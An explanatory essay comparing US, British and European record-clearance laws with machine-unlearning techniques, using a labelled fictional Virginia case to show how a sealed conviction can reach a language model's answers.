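# What expungement law implies about the guarantees machine unlearning must meet

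## How a sealed criminal record ends up in an AI model

A criminal record is the official account of a person's arrests, charges and convictions. In the United States, courts and police forces keep these records, and much of their content is public. Most states also have laws that stop a record from counting against its subject, or remove it from public view, after some years without a new offence. States call this sealing, expungement, erasure or set-aside, and the same word can mean different things in different states. The general term is record clearance.

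Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from text that developers gather in bulk, mostly from the web. That text can include a conviction that a court later seals. Machine unlearning techniques aim to remove such information from a trained model, or at least from its answers. Whether any of them helps a person with a cleared record depends on what the law entitles that person to and how the record reached the AI system.

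Many people in the US have a criminal record, but the number is poorly measured. Hsu (2026), in *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment*, gives the usual estimate of more than 70 million adults, which analysts extrapolated from FBI and state data. The estimate includes felonies, misdemeanours and some arrests that did not lead to a conviction. PolitiFact checked a politician's claim that this amounts to one adult in three and found it correct by the FBI's definition, but called the term "criminal record" ambiguous and noted that there are no federal data on how many people have a conviction. Sawyer and Wagner (2022) give an estimate of 19 million people with felony convictions.

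Few people who could clear a criminal record have done so. Hsu cites a 2020 estimate by the Berkeley law professor Colleen Chien that at least 20 million people could clear some or all of their record under existing law but had not. This is partly because most states long required people to petition a court, with fees, forms and waiting periods. In 2018 Pennsylvania became the first state to clear some records automatically, and *Chasing a Clean Slate* (Lageson and Corda, 2024) lists eleven states that followed. Virginia's scheme took effect in July 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported State Police estimates that automatic sealing there would apply to about 112,000 offences that ended in a conviction and some 942,000 misdemeanour charges that did not, and that another 733,000 people could petition. Keeping AI models up to date with record clearance would therefore mean handling hundreds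 of thousands of names, in monthly batches.

### Copies made before the court acts

Clearance worked fairly well when a criminal record was a paper file in a courthouse. Employers had to ask the clerk for a physical copy, so sealing the file largely kept the record from them. The CSG Justice Center's *Beyond Confidentiality* (2023) reports that criminal histories are now cheap and easy to find online, through commercial background-check providers, mugshot sites, news organisations and social media, and that each electronic copy can be copied again.

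The copying is mostly lawful and starts in the first days and months of a case. Police publish logs of arrests, jails post rosters of the people they hold, often with photographs, and the public has a common-law right to inspect and copy court files. Governments also sell or give records in bulk to screening companies, which compile criminal histories for background checks. Clearance comes years later. Hsu puts the usual waiting period at one to ten years without a new offence.

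Lageson and Corda argue that clearance law rests on a failed premise, that there is only one criminal record to clear. Public agencies and private firms may hold dozens of pieces of digital information about the same arrest or conviction, and a clearance order "only addresses the state's version of a criminal record". Some firms fail to update their data or delete what a court has expunged. A 2016 article by Sharon Dietrich, which Lageson and Corda cite, found that many background-check companies had no procedure for learning of expunged cases. A few newspapers now clean up their archives on request, but informally. The copies can also be wrong. About 30 per cent of the rap sheets in the FBI's national index lack the final outcome of the case, so an arrest that ended in a dismissal may permanently look unresolved.

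### An invented case: Dana Reyes

Dana Reyes is fictional, but the law in her case is real. In March 2016 a Virginia court convicted her of petit larceny, the theft of something of modest value. She has had no conviction since. Petit larceny is on the state's short list of misdemeanours for automatic sealing. Under the Code of Virginia's *Automatic sealing of offenses resulting in conviction*, an offence on that list qualifies after seven years without a new conviction. Reyes's offence qualified in March 2023, more than three years before automatic sealing began.

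Under the Code of Virginia's *Process for automatic sealing of offenses resulting in a conviction*, at least once a month the State Police search their central database for eligible offences and send a list to the court system. The clerk of each circuit court then draws up an order with the names, and a judge enters it. Reyes's name was on such an order in September 2026. If the search had missed her, she could have petitioned the court herself. The order is also sealed, so an AI developer has no public list of people with sealed records to consult.

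Her record still exists. According to the Associated Press, police, courts and prosecutors in Virginia keep access to sealed records, as do some employers, such as hospitals. The September change affected who else may see it. The Virginia State Police's *Sealing of Criminal Records* lists whose records the sealing statutes cover: the central criminal database, the courts, police departments and sheriffs' offices, and the Department of Motor Vehicles. The statutes also prohibit background-check companies from sharing sealed records. The State Police page does not mention newspapers or mugshot sites.

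Now the AI model. A developer trained it in 2025, a year before the order, on text that included 12 documents mentioning Reyes's conviction:

- the court's own online page for the case
- a round-up of court cases in a local newspaper, and four copies of it on other websites
- two pages on mugshot sites
- three free listings on people-search sites
- a blog post by a former neighbour, who calls her only "Dana R."

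A thirteenth document, a charity's newsletter from summer 2016, thanks Reyes by name among the volunteers "completing court-ordered hours" but mentions no offence. Two copies of the record outside the training text also matter. The newspaper's round-up is still online, and a property manager has a 2019 screening report on Reyes in a drawer.

The figure of 12 is purely an assumption. Developers of the leading models do not publish their training text, so a real person in Reyes's position could not find out the actual number.

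### Four routes into an answer

Training, a search, a document supplied by a user, or inference can each lead an AI system to state the conviction or to use it without stating it. All four routes are possible in Reyes's case, though inference is only barely possible.

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, software feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. Suppose the newspaper's line reads "Dana Reyes, 24, of Roanoke, guilty of petit larceny". Each time the software processes one of the four copies of that line, it adjusts the weights so that "petit larceny"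 becomes slightly more probable after her name and town. That tendency would remain even if the developer later deleted every document.

Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, the usual phrasing of court reports, and the fact that larceny is a kind of theft. But models also memorise some specific passages almost exactly, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). A model has memorised a passage or a fact when its weights alone are enough to reproduce it.

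Extraction means getting a model to output information from its training data. A researcher might do this on purpose by typing the first half of the newspaper's line and letting the model continue, or a new colleague might do it by accident by asking a chatbot who Dana Reyes is. Text that recurs often in the training data is easier to extract than text that occurs once, but success rates vary considerably between models and techniques, so someone would have to test whether twelve documents are enough.

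The search route involves no memorisation. Many AI systems search the live web or a document store, which is a private collection of files, before they answer. Software adds passages that seem relevant to the model's input, next to the user's question, and the model composes an answer from them. The newspaper's round-up is still online, so a chatbot with web search can report Reyes's conviction even if none of the 12 documents was in its training text. A screening company that connects a model to its own files has a worse problem, because its document store consists of criminal records, some of them out of date.

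The user may also supply the record. The property manager takes the 2019 report out of the drawer, uploads a scan and asks for a summary of the applicant's history. The conviction is then in the model's input, and neither the court nor the developer had a chance to intervene. But some people have good reason to give a model a criminal record, so not every case of this kind is a leak. Hsu writes about Rasa Legal, a startup that has helped to clear the records of 34,000 people in Utah, Arizona and Pennsylvania. It uses AI to code court cases, analyse who is eligible for expungement and draft the statements that go to the judge, all of which involves reading criminal records. Reyes herself might paste in her old court papers to ask what sealing means for her. A system that refused to process any conviction would fail the people clearance laws exist to help.

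A model can infer a conviction without any document that mentions it. From the charity's newsletter, a capable model can work out that a court ordered Reyes to do community service in 2016, and the obvious guess is a minor offence. Gaps in a work history can be weaker evidence of a conviction. If the guess is wrong, the model has made a false accusation. If it is right, the person who asked now has good reason to suspect the conviction that the court sealed, and it makes little difference to Reyes that the guess didn't come from a copy of the record.

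### Removal and suppression

Researchers use "unlearning" for two aims, and Bogen and colleagues mainly object that people conflate them. Removal makes a model's weights independent of chosen training data, as if the model had never processed it. Suppression makes a model, or the software around it, unlikely to output chosen information, which may well still be in the weights. Removal was the original aim. From about 2016, technical experts and policymakers saw it as a way to carry out the European Union's "right to be forgotten", under which people can demand that companies delete their personal data. Suppression became a second aim once models began to write free text and people started to worry about the outputs themselves.

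If Reyes's conviction were in a database table, a clerk could delete the row, and later queries of that table would return nothing. A developer can similarly search the training text for her name and remove the documents that contain it, though the search would miss any that call her "Dana R." The model itself has no separate entry for her conviction that a developer could delete, because each document changed a vast number of weights by minute amounts, and those same weights store what the model learned from everything else it trained on.

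So removal, strictly speaking, usually means taking the 12 documents out of the training text and training a new model on the rest. This is often too expensive for today's largest models, so researchers look for cheaper procedures with a similar result. Even successful removal doesn't determine what the new model will output. Bogen and colleagues say, for example, that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and still have a model that produces something very like him. Models generalise from whatever data is left, which in Reyes's case includes the charity's newsletter.

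Suppression takes fewer resources than removal. A developer can filter the model's outputs or train it further to decline certain questions. Bogen and colleagues call these methods "necessarily imperfect", since nobody can foresee every request or control what people do with an answer. They doubt that either kind of unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. Much of their argument follows from the definitions, so better models do not weaken it. But the claim that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a particular training example in the weights describes the state of the art in 2024, and researchers who edit trained models have been working to overcome that limit.

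Removal addresses only the first route, the training data. A model retrained without the 12 documents will still summarise the property manager's report on request and repeat the newspaper's round-up when a search returns it. An output filter can in principle catch Reyes's conviction whichever route it came by, but it needs something to match against. The simplest version is a list that pairs Reyes's name with petit larceny, which would leave the developer keeping a small criminal-records database made up entirely of sealed cases.

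## What the statutes order when they say seal, expunge or delete

Whether a developer should remove Reyes's conviction from a model, or only stop the model from repeating it, depends on what the law that cleared her record requires. The name of the remedy does not reliably show this. Traditionally, expungement eliminated both the conviction and its record, while sealing only limited who could see the record. The CSG Justice Center found that the two words no longer indicate any difference in effect. In Louisiana an "expungement" leaves the conviction standing, while Ohio law treats a "sealed" conviction as one that never occurred.

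### Six laws compared

Illinois comes closest to what most people imagine expungement is. In the text that applied before a 2026 amendment, Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Expungement, sealing, and immediate sealing* defined "expunge" as physically destroying the records or returning them to the person, and obliterating the person's name from official indexes and public records. But the circuit court keeps its own file and impounds it, which means locking it away until a judge orders otherwise. Any index the clerk issued before the order stays unchanged. After a person completes some kinds of probation, the State Police also keep their file and may produce it if the person is arrested again for a similar offence.

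Illinois reserves expungement mainly for arrests that ended in acquittal, dismissal, release without charge or a completed period of supervision, so most people with a conviction cannot get it. Reyes, who has an ordinary conviction, would have to ask for sealing, under which agencies keep the record but don't release it without a court order. An outsider who asked about her would not be able to tell whether her record had been sealed or expunged, because in both cases an agency must reply to people without a right of access "as it does in response to inquiries when no records ever existed".

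Ezel's *Expungement Petition* (2026), a worksheet for people filling in the Illinois court forms, dates the amendment to June 2026. Since then "seal" has had two meanings within the same section. The older meaning still applies to most records. For records sealed under one new subsection, the clerk impounds the file but must give the State Police the outcome of the case on request, without a court order. Illinois also defines "expunge" separately for juvenile cases. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 100-1162*, the juvenile definition covers the minor's name in any "electronic database", a phrase the adult definition lacked. Both definitions depend on there being an entry that a clerk can strike out, and a model's weights contain no such entry.

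New Jersey has kept the word "expungement" but changed its definition. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Definition of expungement* (2014) had the original 1979 wording, "extraction and isolation" of all records held by courts, jails and police. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning expungement eligibility and procedures* (2019) changed this to extraction, sealing, impounding or isolation, which is the wording the New Jersey State Police quote on their expungement portal. Read literally, the old definition required agencies to take a record out of the files and isolate it, while the new one requires only one of four steps, none of which is destruction. In a December 2025 leaflet, the state's public defender, NJOPD (2025), gives clients nearly the same definition and tells them that the record will no longer appear in fingerprint-based background checks.

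Texas goes further than New Jersey. Its Code of Criminal Procedure forbids anyone to release, maintain, disseminate or use expunged records for any purpose. The ban on maintaining records is unusual because a holder can break it just by keeping the file. If that ban applied to a model's weights, the developer would have to remove the information, not just suppress it. A person whose records are expunged may deny both the arrest and the expungement order, although under oath in a criminal case they may say only that the matter has been expunged. As in Illinois, expungement is mostly for people whose arrest did not end in a conviction.

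The United States has no general federal record-clearance law. Section 3607(c) of title 18 of the US Code covers only people who were under 21 when they committed a first offence of simple drug possession and who completed probation without a conviction. The court orders officials to expunge every reference to the case from their records, except for a non-public record kept by the Department of Justice. Courts may use that record only to check whether someone has already had this relief, which a person can receive only once.

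When Michigan "sets aside" a conviction, the person "shall be considered not to have been previously convicted", in the wording quoted by the CSG Justice Center. This changes the person's legal status but leaves the record in place, and the state police keep a non-public copy. Set-asides still seem to help people. The CSG Justice Center cites a 2020 study by J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, who found that within a year of a Michigan set-aside, people's wages rose to more than 22 per cent above their earlier trajectory. Some of that rise might have happened without the set-aside, since people often apply for clearance when they are looking for better work.

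Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 also changes a person's legal status, but the police keep the record. After a period that depends on the sentence, a conviction becomes "spent", and the law treats the person as if they had never committed the offence. An employer's question about past convictions legally excludes spent ones, and a spent conviction is not a proper ground for refusing to hire someone or dismissing them. Many jobs, such as work with children, are exempt. Officials who disclose a spent conviction outside their duties commit an offence, and a publisher who reveals one out of malice cannot rely on its truth as a defence to libel.

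Under the British scheme, unlike the American ones, no court makes an order when a conviction becomes spent, so there is no list of names, public or secret. Anyone who knows the sentence, its date and whether the person offended again can work out whether the conviction is spent. An AI developer could in principle do this from the training documents alone, though a newspaper report from the day of sentencing will not mention later offences.

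### What Virginia orders

Reyes's record falls under Virginia's new chapter on sealing. The Code of Virginia's *Sealing defined; effect of sealing* defines sealing as prohibiting public access to the official records unless release serves a listed purpose. The definition does not require anyone to alter the record. State agencies may still share it with each other and with federal agencies when their legal duties call for it.

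The Code of Virginia's *Disposition of records when an offense is sealed* sets out the practical steps. An electronic record counts as sealed once someone moves it offline or to "a confidential and secure area inaccessible from normal use", provided that only the records manager or a designee can open it. Sealing Reyes's entry in a court database can therefore amount to moving it and changing the permissions. For paper records, a clerk complies by moving the main case file to a locked room. Clerks do not have to redact order books, land records or microfilm, and courts may keep publishing opinions about cases that are now sealed. A model trained on published opinions could thus learn of a sealed conviction from a document that the state keeps public. Under the code, a sealed record's survival in such places does not entitle a screening company to pass it on.

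Officials have to give different answers about the same sealed record. If the property manager asks the sheriff's office about Reyes's conviction, the office must reply that no record exists. If he asks the court clerk for the case file, the clerk must reply that it is sealed and that he needs a court order to see it, which tells him that there was a case. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Regulations Relating to Criminal History Record Information Use and Security*, there is a third answer, because criminal justice agencies may not "confirm or deny" a record to people who are not entitled to it. A developer who trains a chatbot to decline questions about sealed cases must choose among the same kinds of answer. A refusal that mentions sealing, like the clerk's reply, reveals much of what Reyes wanted to keep private.

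Reyes may deny the conviction to any state or local agency and to any private employer "in the Commonwealth", and doing so is not perjury. The same chapter of the Code of Virginia, *Sealing of Criminal History Record Information and Court Records*, also bars landlords, insurers, colleges and most employers from requiring applicants to disclose a sealed record. Application forms that ask about convictions must tell people that they can leave out sealed ones. But Reyes must disclose the conviction if she applies for a job with a police department, or for one where the law requires the employer to ask, and she can be prosecuted for perjury if she knowingly hides it.

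The chapter has no general rule against considering a sealed conviction that someone already knows about. The property manager may not make Reyes reveal hers, but nothing in the chapter stops him from reading the 2019 report in his drawer and turning her down because of it. But if Reyes were convicted again, the code would require the court to consider the sealed larceny at sentencing, and any pre-sentence report would have to mention it.

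Sealing can also be undone. If a court sealed a conviction contrary to law, a party has two years to ask to have the order voided. Voiding it would be of little use if the custodian had already destroyed the file. Illinois deals with the same problem by having agencies seal a record, but not yet expunge it, while the expungement order is under appeal.

Virginia also has an older expungement law, which covers charges that did not lead to a conviction. The Legal Aid Justice Center's *Virginia's New Record-Sealing Law* (2023) says the difference between expungement and sealing in Virginia is "not much." Under the state's regulations, to "expunge" a record is only to remove it from public inspection or normal access, whereas to "destroy" it is to eliminate it, for example by shredding or burning. The expunged record goes into a sealed file with an index of names, so that a court can call for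 it later, and nothing in the ordinary files may reveal that it exists.

The same regulations are stricter about some copies. If an agency holds a rap sheet from the central database that includes the expunged case, it must destroy the sheet and get a clean one when it next needs it. It makes sense to destroy the copy while keeping the original under lock, since the agency can always replace the copy. A model that has memorised a conviction is more like the rap sheet than the original record. The rule binds only criminal justice agencies, so it does not apply to the developer of a public chatbot. But a police force that had trained its own model on rap sheets would find it harder to justify keeping the weights after an expungement.

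### What "delete" means for a screening company

Most of the duties above fall on officials, but Virginia also regulates screening companies, a group that excludes the news media and may or may not include AI developers. Under the Code of Virginia's *Dissemination of criminal history records and traffic history records by business screening*, a company that knows a record is sealed must promptly "delete" it, whatever its source. The code defines deleting a record as ceasing to disseminate it, except to recipients whom the law authorises. The company may keep the record to resolve disputes about the record's accuracy or the company's compliance.

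Under Virginia's definition, a company can therefore "delete" Reyes's conviction and still keep the record. In machine unlearning terms, this is suppression with an access list, and a company could comply without changing the stored data. The word "delete" misleads even careful readers. The CSG Justice Center warns that labels do not determine effects, yet it describes the Virginia law as requiring companies to delete information about cleared records "from their databases".

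The duty depends on what the company knows, so the code requires each company to register with the State Police and receive electronic notices of sealing orders. The company must keep the notices confidential, use them only to delete sealed records, and then delete the notices too. For the notices, "delete" can hardly have its special meaning, which concerns criminal history records in the company's files. The evident aim is to keep companies from compiling a list of everyone whose record a court has sealed.

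That is a problem for output filters that work from a list of names and offences. A screening company could not keep its notices for use in such a filter once it had acted on them. It may retain the old record, but the code allows this for resolving disputes, and it is unclear whether that includes running a filter. The company would also have no old record for a person it had never screened, although a model it uses could have learned about that person elsewhere.

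The code also requires a company to state when it collected each record and to warn that some records may have been sealed since. If the company breaks the rules, the person can claim $1,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation.

### Six duties

These laws use the same few words for different things, but each of their orders falls into one of six types. Destruction requires someone to destroy or obliterate the record. Non-disclosure forbids revealing a cleared record to people who have no right to see it. The right of denial lets the person answer as if the arrest or conviction had not happened. Non-use keeps a cleared record from counting in a decision, such as hiring or renting out a home. Permitted access keeps the record open to named bodies or for named purposes, so the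 custodian must preserve it and be able to find it. Notice and updating requires passing on news of a clearance and correcting copies already in circulation.

The table sets the seven laws against these duties. The Illinois row gives the text before the 2026 amendment.

| Law and label | Destruction | Non-disclosure | Right of denial | Non-use | Permitted access | Notice and updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
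| Virginia, "sealing" | No | Yes | To agencies and employers in the state; on housing and insurance forms | Narrow; no general ban | 28 listed purposes | To known holders and registered screening companies |
| Illinois, "expungement" | Police files; not the court's | Yes, as if no record existed | To employers | In employment and licensing | By court order; some police files after a new arrest | Court sends the order to police and prosecutors |
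| New Jersey, "expungement" | Not in the definition | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Case treated as not having occurred, with exceptions | Courts and police, for listed purposes | Order goes to agencies that hold records |
| Texas, "expunction" | Yes, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes; limited under oath in criminal cases | Yes | Very limited | To agencies, and to private buyers of state data |
| US Code, section 3607(c), "expungement" | All official references but one | Yes | To any inquiry | Earlier legal status restored | Courts, to check for earlier relief | None in the section |
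| Michigan, "set aside" | No | Yes | Not spelled out in the quoted wording | Treated as not convicted, with exceptions | Courts and police, for listed purposes | Order goes to police |
| Great Britain, "spent" | No | Mainly on officials | Yes, with exempt jobs | In employment, with exempt jobs | Criminal courts and exempt jobs | None |

Every law in the table limits disclosure in some way but keeps some access open. The laws differ most on the duty to destroy records. Three of the four that use the label "expungement" or "expunction" order at least some destruction, so the label is some evidence of that duty, but New Jersey's definition shows that it is not reliable evidence.

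The CSG Justice Center counted state policies nationwide through the end of the 2021 legislative sessions. By then, 28 states had overridden the legal barriers that would otherwise follow from a cleared record. A national inventory lists around 40,000 of these barriers, which are provisions of state law that restrict jobs, licences and other rights because of a criminal history. Nineteen states prohibited decision-makers from asking about cleared records, and 18 gave people an explicit right to deny or refuse to acknowledge them when an employer asked. Seven states extended that right to questions from anyone. Only five barred private employers from considering a cleared record in hiring.

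The counts are five years old, and today's totals are probably higher because states have mostly been widening their clearance laws. Still, the gap between 18 and five shows that legislatures were much more willing to let a person keep quiet about a conviction than to stop an employer from acting on one it had found out about. That approach protects people less well now that an employer can ask a chatbot about them.

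Protection also tends to stop at the state line. The CSG Justice Center notes that employers may ask about and use a record cleared in another state unless their own state's law forbids it. Virginia's right of denial, for example, does not cover what Reyes tells an employer in Maryland. A model's developer, however, serves users in both states from the same weights.

### Less than erasure, more than silence

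Most of these laws require less than removing a record from a model. A developer that retrained its model without the 12 documents about Reyes would do more than Virginia requires of its own State Police, who keep the full entry and restrict who can see it. Removal could even interfere with a lawful use if an office relied on the model for the record. Suppose a probation office uses an AI system to draft pre-sentence reports. If Reyes were convicted again, the report would have to include her sealed larceny, so the system would need access to it. A landlord's chatbot built on the same model should not reveal it. The two systems can share weights, in which case the law's distinction has to lie in what each can retrieve and to whom it can disclose it. Removing the record from the shared weights would do no harm as long as the official file remained, because a sensible office would take the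 conviction from that file and not from what a model learned from a newspaper.

Texas is the main exception. It bans maintaining an expunged record, so a holder probably can't comply by keeping the record and promising not to mention it. Developers who want one method for all states would have to plan for that rule, even though it covers few convictions.

A model that never states the conviction can still defeat the purpose of clearing it. Suppose Reyes applies for a job at a Virginia shop and writes that she has no convictions, which is legally true. The shop's AI system compares her form with what it has learned about her and marks the answer "inconsistent with other information". The system has not mentioned larceny or disclosed any record, but she has lost the benefit of her right to deny the conviction and now looks dishonest. In Illinois, which bars employers from considering a cleared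 record, a system that silently moved her down the list of applicants because of that record could also create a legal problem for the employer, and a filter on the system's wording would not detect it.

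## Whether the law binds the companies that build and run models

Virginia's sealing chapter puts most of its duties on courts, police forces and other custodians, and the developer of the model trained on data about Reyes's conviction is none of these. The developer is most likely to have a duty under the chapter if it counts as a screening company, which a maker of general-purpose models probably doesn't. A company that sells a hiring tool is more likely to count as one. European data protection law covers both companies, though regulators there disagree about whether it applies to a model's weights. Where no law binds a developer, it can still adopt the standard in clearance statutes, or its customers can use those statutes to write contract terms.

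### Virginia's definition of a screening company

Under the Code of Virginia, a business screening service is a person or company "engaged in the business" of gathering, compiling, evaluating or passing on people's criminal or traffic records from Virginia. The definition excludes government bodies and the news media, so this rule does not stop the newspaper from keeping its round-up of court cases online. A developer that copied the round-up into its training text may not be covered by the newspaper's exemption, because that exemption is for the publisher and a screening company's duty to delete applies "regardless of the source of the record".

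The definition of a record is circular. A screening service is a company that deals in criminal history records, and a criminal history record is information about an identifiable person's arrests, charges or convictions that a screening service has collected. Whether such information counts as a record therefore depends on the business of the company that holds it. Even a line from a newspaper can qualify once a screening service holds it.

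Under a literal reading of the law, a chatbot developer collects criminal records when it gathers web text and disseminates them when its model repeats them. But "engaged in the business" more naturally means that a company deals in records for a living, whereas a developer gathers nearly everything on the web. The registration scheme fits that narrower reading. Companies pay $30,000 a year to receive sealing notices, and the Virginia State Police's *Business Screening Services* page listed 32 registered companies in August 2026, including HireRight, Equifax and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, but no developer of general-purpose models. The list doesn't settle whether developers are covered, because the State Police cannot issue binding opinions and the code allows lawsuits against companies that wrongly failed to register. A developer that sold a tenant-screening feature would find it much harder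 to argue that it was not in the records business.

A hiring tool that reads background reports and scores applicants fits the word "evaluating" well. If the tool only ranks CVs, its seller probably falls outside the definition, even if the underlying model learned about Reyes from the web. The shop that buys the tool has its own duties, though it isn't a screening company. *Virginia Clean Slate Law Imposes New Restrictions on Criminal Background Checks*, a summary by the law firm Woods Rogers, quotes the ban on requiring applicants to disclose sealed convictions "in any application, interview, or otherwise". A wilful violation is a misdemeanour. The quoted wording doesn't exempt interviews conducted by a chatbot, so an employer has reason to check what its chatbot asks.

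The hardest case is a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer disseminates the weights, but they can be a record under the code only if they contain identifying information, and whether they do is debatable. European regulators have argued about almost the same question.

### Knowing that a record is sealed

Even a company that clearly fits the definition must delete a record only if it knows the record is sealed. Registered companies learn this from an online portal, which the Virginia State Police's *Business Screening Service User Agreement* (2026) requires them to check for new sealings every day before they send out any records. A company that reports a sealed record before the notice reaches the portal does not breach the agreement if it had checked within the previous 24 hours. When it finds out, it must delete the record and tell the recipients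 that the record is sealed. Telling them corrects the report, but it also confirms to an employer that the applicant has a sealed record. The duty to tell recipients probably doesn't apply to the property manager's 2019 report on Reyes, since her conviction was not sealed when the company supplied the report.

An unregistered developer gets no notices and cannot look up the orders, because they are sealed. Reyes could write to it and enclose her order. If the developer were a screening company, her letter would give it the knowledge that triggers the duty, and disputing the record would entitle her to a free investigation and an answer within 30 days. If it is not a screening company, her letter has no legal force under this part of the code. Virginia's general privacy statute, the Consumer Data Protection Act, includes a right to deletion, but it exempts publicly available information, and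 a developer would surely argue that this exemption covers a conviction reported in a newspaper.

Suppression is enough for companies covered by the scheme, given what the code means by "delete". The Virginia State Police tell them to build systems that "immediately suppress or delete" whatever the notices list.

A company sued for the $1,000 or actual damages can limit the legal fees it owes by making a written settlement offer within ten days of being served. Unless the court awards damages worth more than the offer, the company does not pay the plaintiff's later legal costs. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for wilful violations. If the company carries on after the attorney general sends it a warning by certified mail, that counts as initial evidence of wilfulness. The code does not specify whether a company commits one violation or 50 when its chatbot gives the same answer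 to 50 users.

The version of the rule that legislators approved in 2025 covers sealed records but not expunged ones, so a person whose charge ended in an acquittal could have less protection from screening companies than Reyes, who was convicted. A committee draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 230* (2026) proposed adding expunged records and notifying companies of them.

### The federal duty of accuracy

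The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers consumer reporting agencies, which are, broadly, businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing. Most screening companies are included. When these agencies prepare a report, they must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The developer of a general chatbot can argue that it does not compile information for that purpose. A vendor that gathers outside data on applicants and sells employers a score has a weaker argument. If the Act applies to the vendor, the duty covers its reports whether a clerk or a language model wrote them.

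Regulators have used the accuracy duty against companies that reported cleared records. In 2012 the screening company HireRight agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that HireRight had failed to update its reports to reflect changes such as expungements, so employers sometimes saw convictions that should no longer have been listed. It also alleged several unrelated failures, including reporting the wrong person's record. HireRight did not admit a violation, and no court had to decide whether reporting an expunged conviction breaks the Act.

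The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, tried to settle that question in a 2024 advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening*. In the bureau's view, including a sealed or expunged conviction in a report is "misleading and inaccurate" because a public record of it no longer exists. Companies could comply by reporting only newly gathered information or by checking old data against updated sources. A model that answers from its weights does neither, because its information about a case dates from when someone collected the training text.

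The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, since the bureau was still reviewing what to keep. The Act did not change, but the bureau no longer enforces its reading of the Act, and courts are free to reject that reading.

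A federal court in Virginia has since taken the opposite view, in *Smith v. InformData* (March 2026). A man sued a screening company for reporting old Delaware convictions to a prospective employer through a reseller. The governor had pardoned him in 2020, and a court had expunged the convictions in 2021. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Background Check's Reporting Expunged Conviction Isn't Defamation or Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces much of the ruling. Judge Rossie Alston reasoned that the Act lets companies report convictions indefinitely, and that an expunged conviction is still a conviction under federal law. He also relied on an appeals court's view that information is inaccurate only if someone can objectively and readily verify the error. The company could not have verified the expungement because the public had no access to any record of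 it.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that supports his appeal, argues that the judge applied the wrong part of the Act, because the provision on convictions limits how long companies may report old information and has nothing to do with accuracy. The centre also objects that if a report wrongly lists a felony for someone who has never been convicted of anything, that person's best evidence is that the courts have no record of it, and the ruling gives little weight to that evidence. This seems its strongest objection. The judge answered the related claim that the report was misleading on the narrow ground that the man had not alleged in his complaint that the company presented the records as current.

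The appeal also matters for Virginia's own rule, because a consumer reporting agency that complies with the federal Act counts as complying with the "comparable provisions" of the state code. If the appeal court agrees with Judge Alston, screening companies may argue that they can also report sealed Virginia convictions. But they would have to identify a federal provision comparable to a duty to delete known sealed records. A registered company would also find it hard to claim it didn't know a record was sealed, since it pays for a daily list. InformData registered with the State Police in July 2026.

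### True statements and the First Amendment

If a chatbot told a shop that Reyes was convicted of petit larceny, she would almost certainly lose a defamation suit, because the statement is true. Courts have repeatedly held that clearing a record does not change this. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), a Connecticut woman sued newspapers that kept reports of her drug arrest online after prosecutors dropped the case. State law deemed her never to have been arrested, but the federal appeal court held that such a law "does not and cannot undo historical facts" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). New Jersey's supreme court reached the same result in *G.D. v. Kenny* (2011), where campaign flyers attacked a politician by publicising a former aide's expunged drug conviction.

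In *Nilson v. Layton City* (1995), a federal appeals court ruled that a police officer in Utah had not violated a teacher's constitutional right to privacy by telling a television reporter about his expunged conviction. The court reasoned that expungement had not made public facts private. The ruling concerned only the Constitution, so states can still forbid such disclosures by statute, as many do for officials.

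States have less freedom to silence the press. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing true, lawfully obtained information of public significance only if the punishment serves an interest of the highest order. An order to delete Reyes's conviction from the newspaper's archive would probably fail that test, which helps explain why Virginia exempts the news media. Screening companies have some protection too, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Court treated the sale of data as speech. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was.

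In *The Right to Social Expungement*, Ravid argues that American scholars assume too quickly that the First Amendment rules out a right to be forgotten. He proposes letting people require newspapers to take down stories about an arrest or conviction if the state has since expunged or vacated it, or legalised the conduct. His main example is a woman, M, who had been trafficked and convicted of prostitution. Two successive landlords found a local news story about her conviction and demanded sex as rent. A court later expunged her record, but the newspaper refused to remove the story. Ravid argues that when society stops treating conduct as criminal, the law should extend that leniency to people already punished for it.

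M's case shows how little an expungement can achieve while the story stays online. But a news archive also documents what police and courts did, and deleting stories makes their conduct harder to examine. For Reyes, a takedown would stop web searches from finding the round-up and keep it out of future training text, but it would not change the existing weights. A narrower rule might leave the archive alone and restrict only what a service reveals when someone asks about a person by name. European courts have done something like this with search engines.

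### European law on criminal convictions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when it is public. Article 10 allows processing of data about criminal convictions only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A developer that trains on crime reports from the web is not an official authority, so it needs that legal authorisation. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, for instance because the company no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. The right does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A person can apply directly to the company, which must weigh the request even if no court has cleared the person's record.

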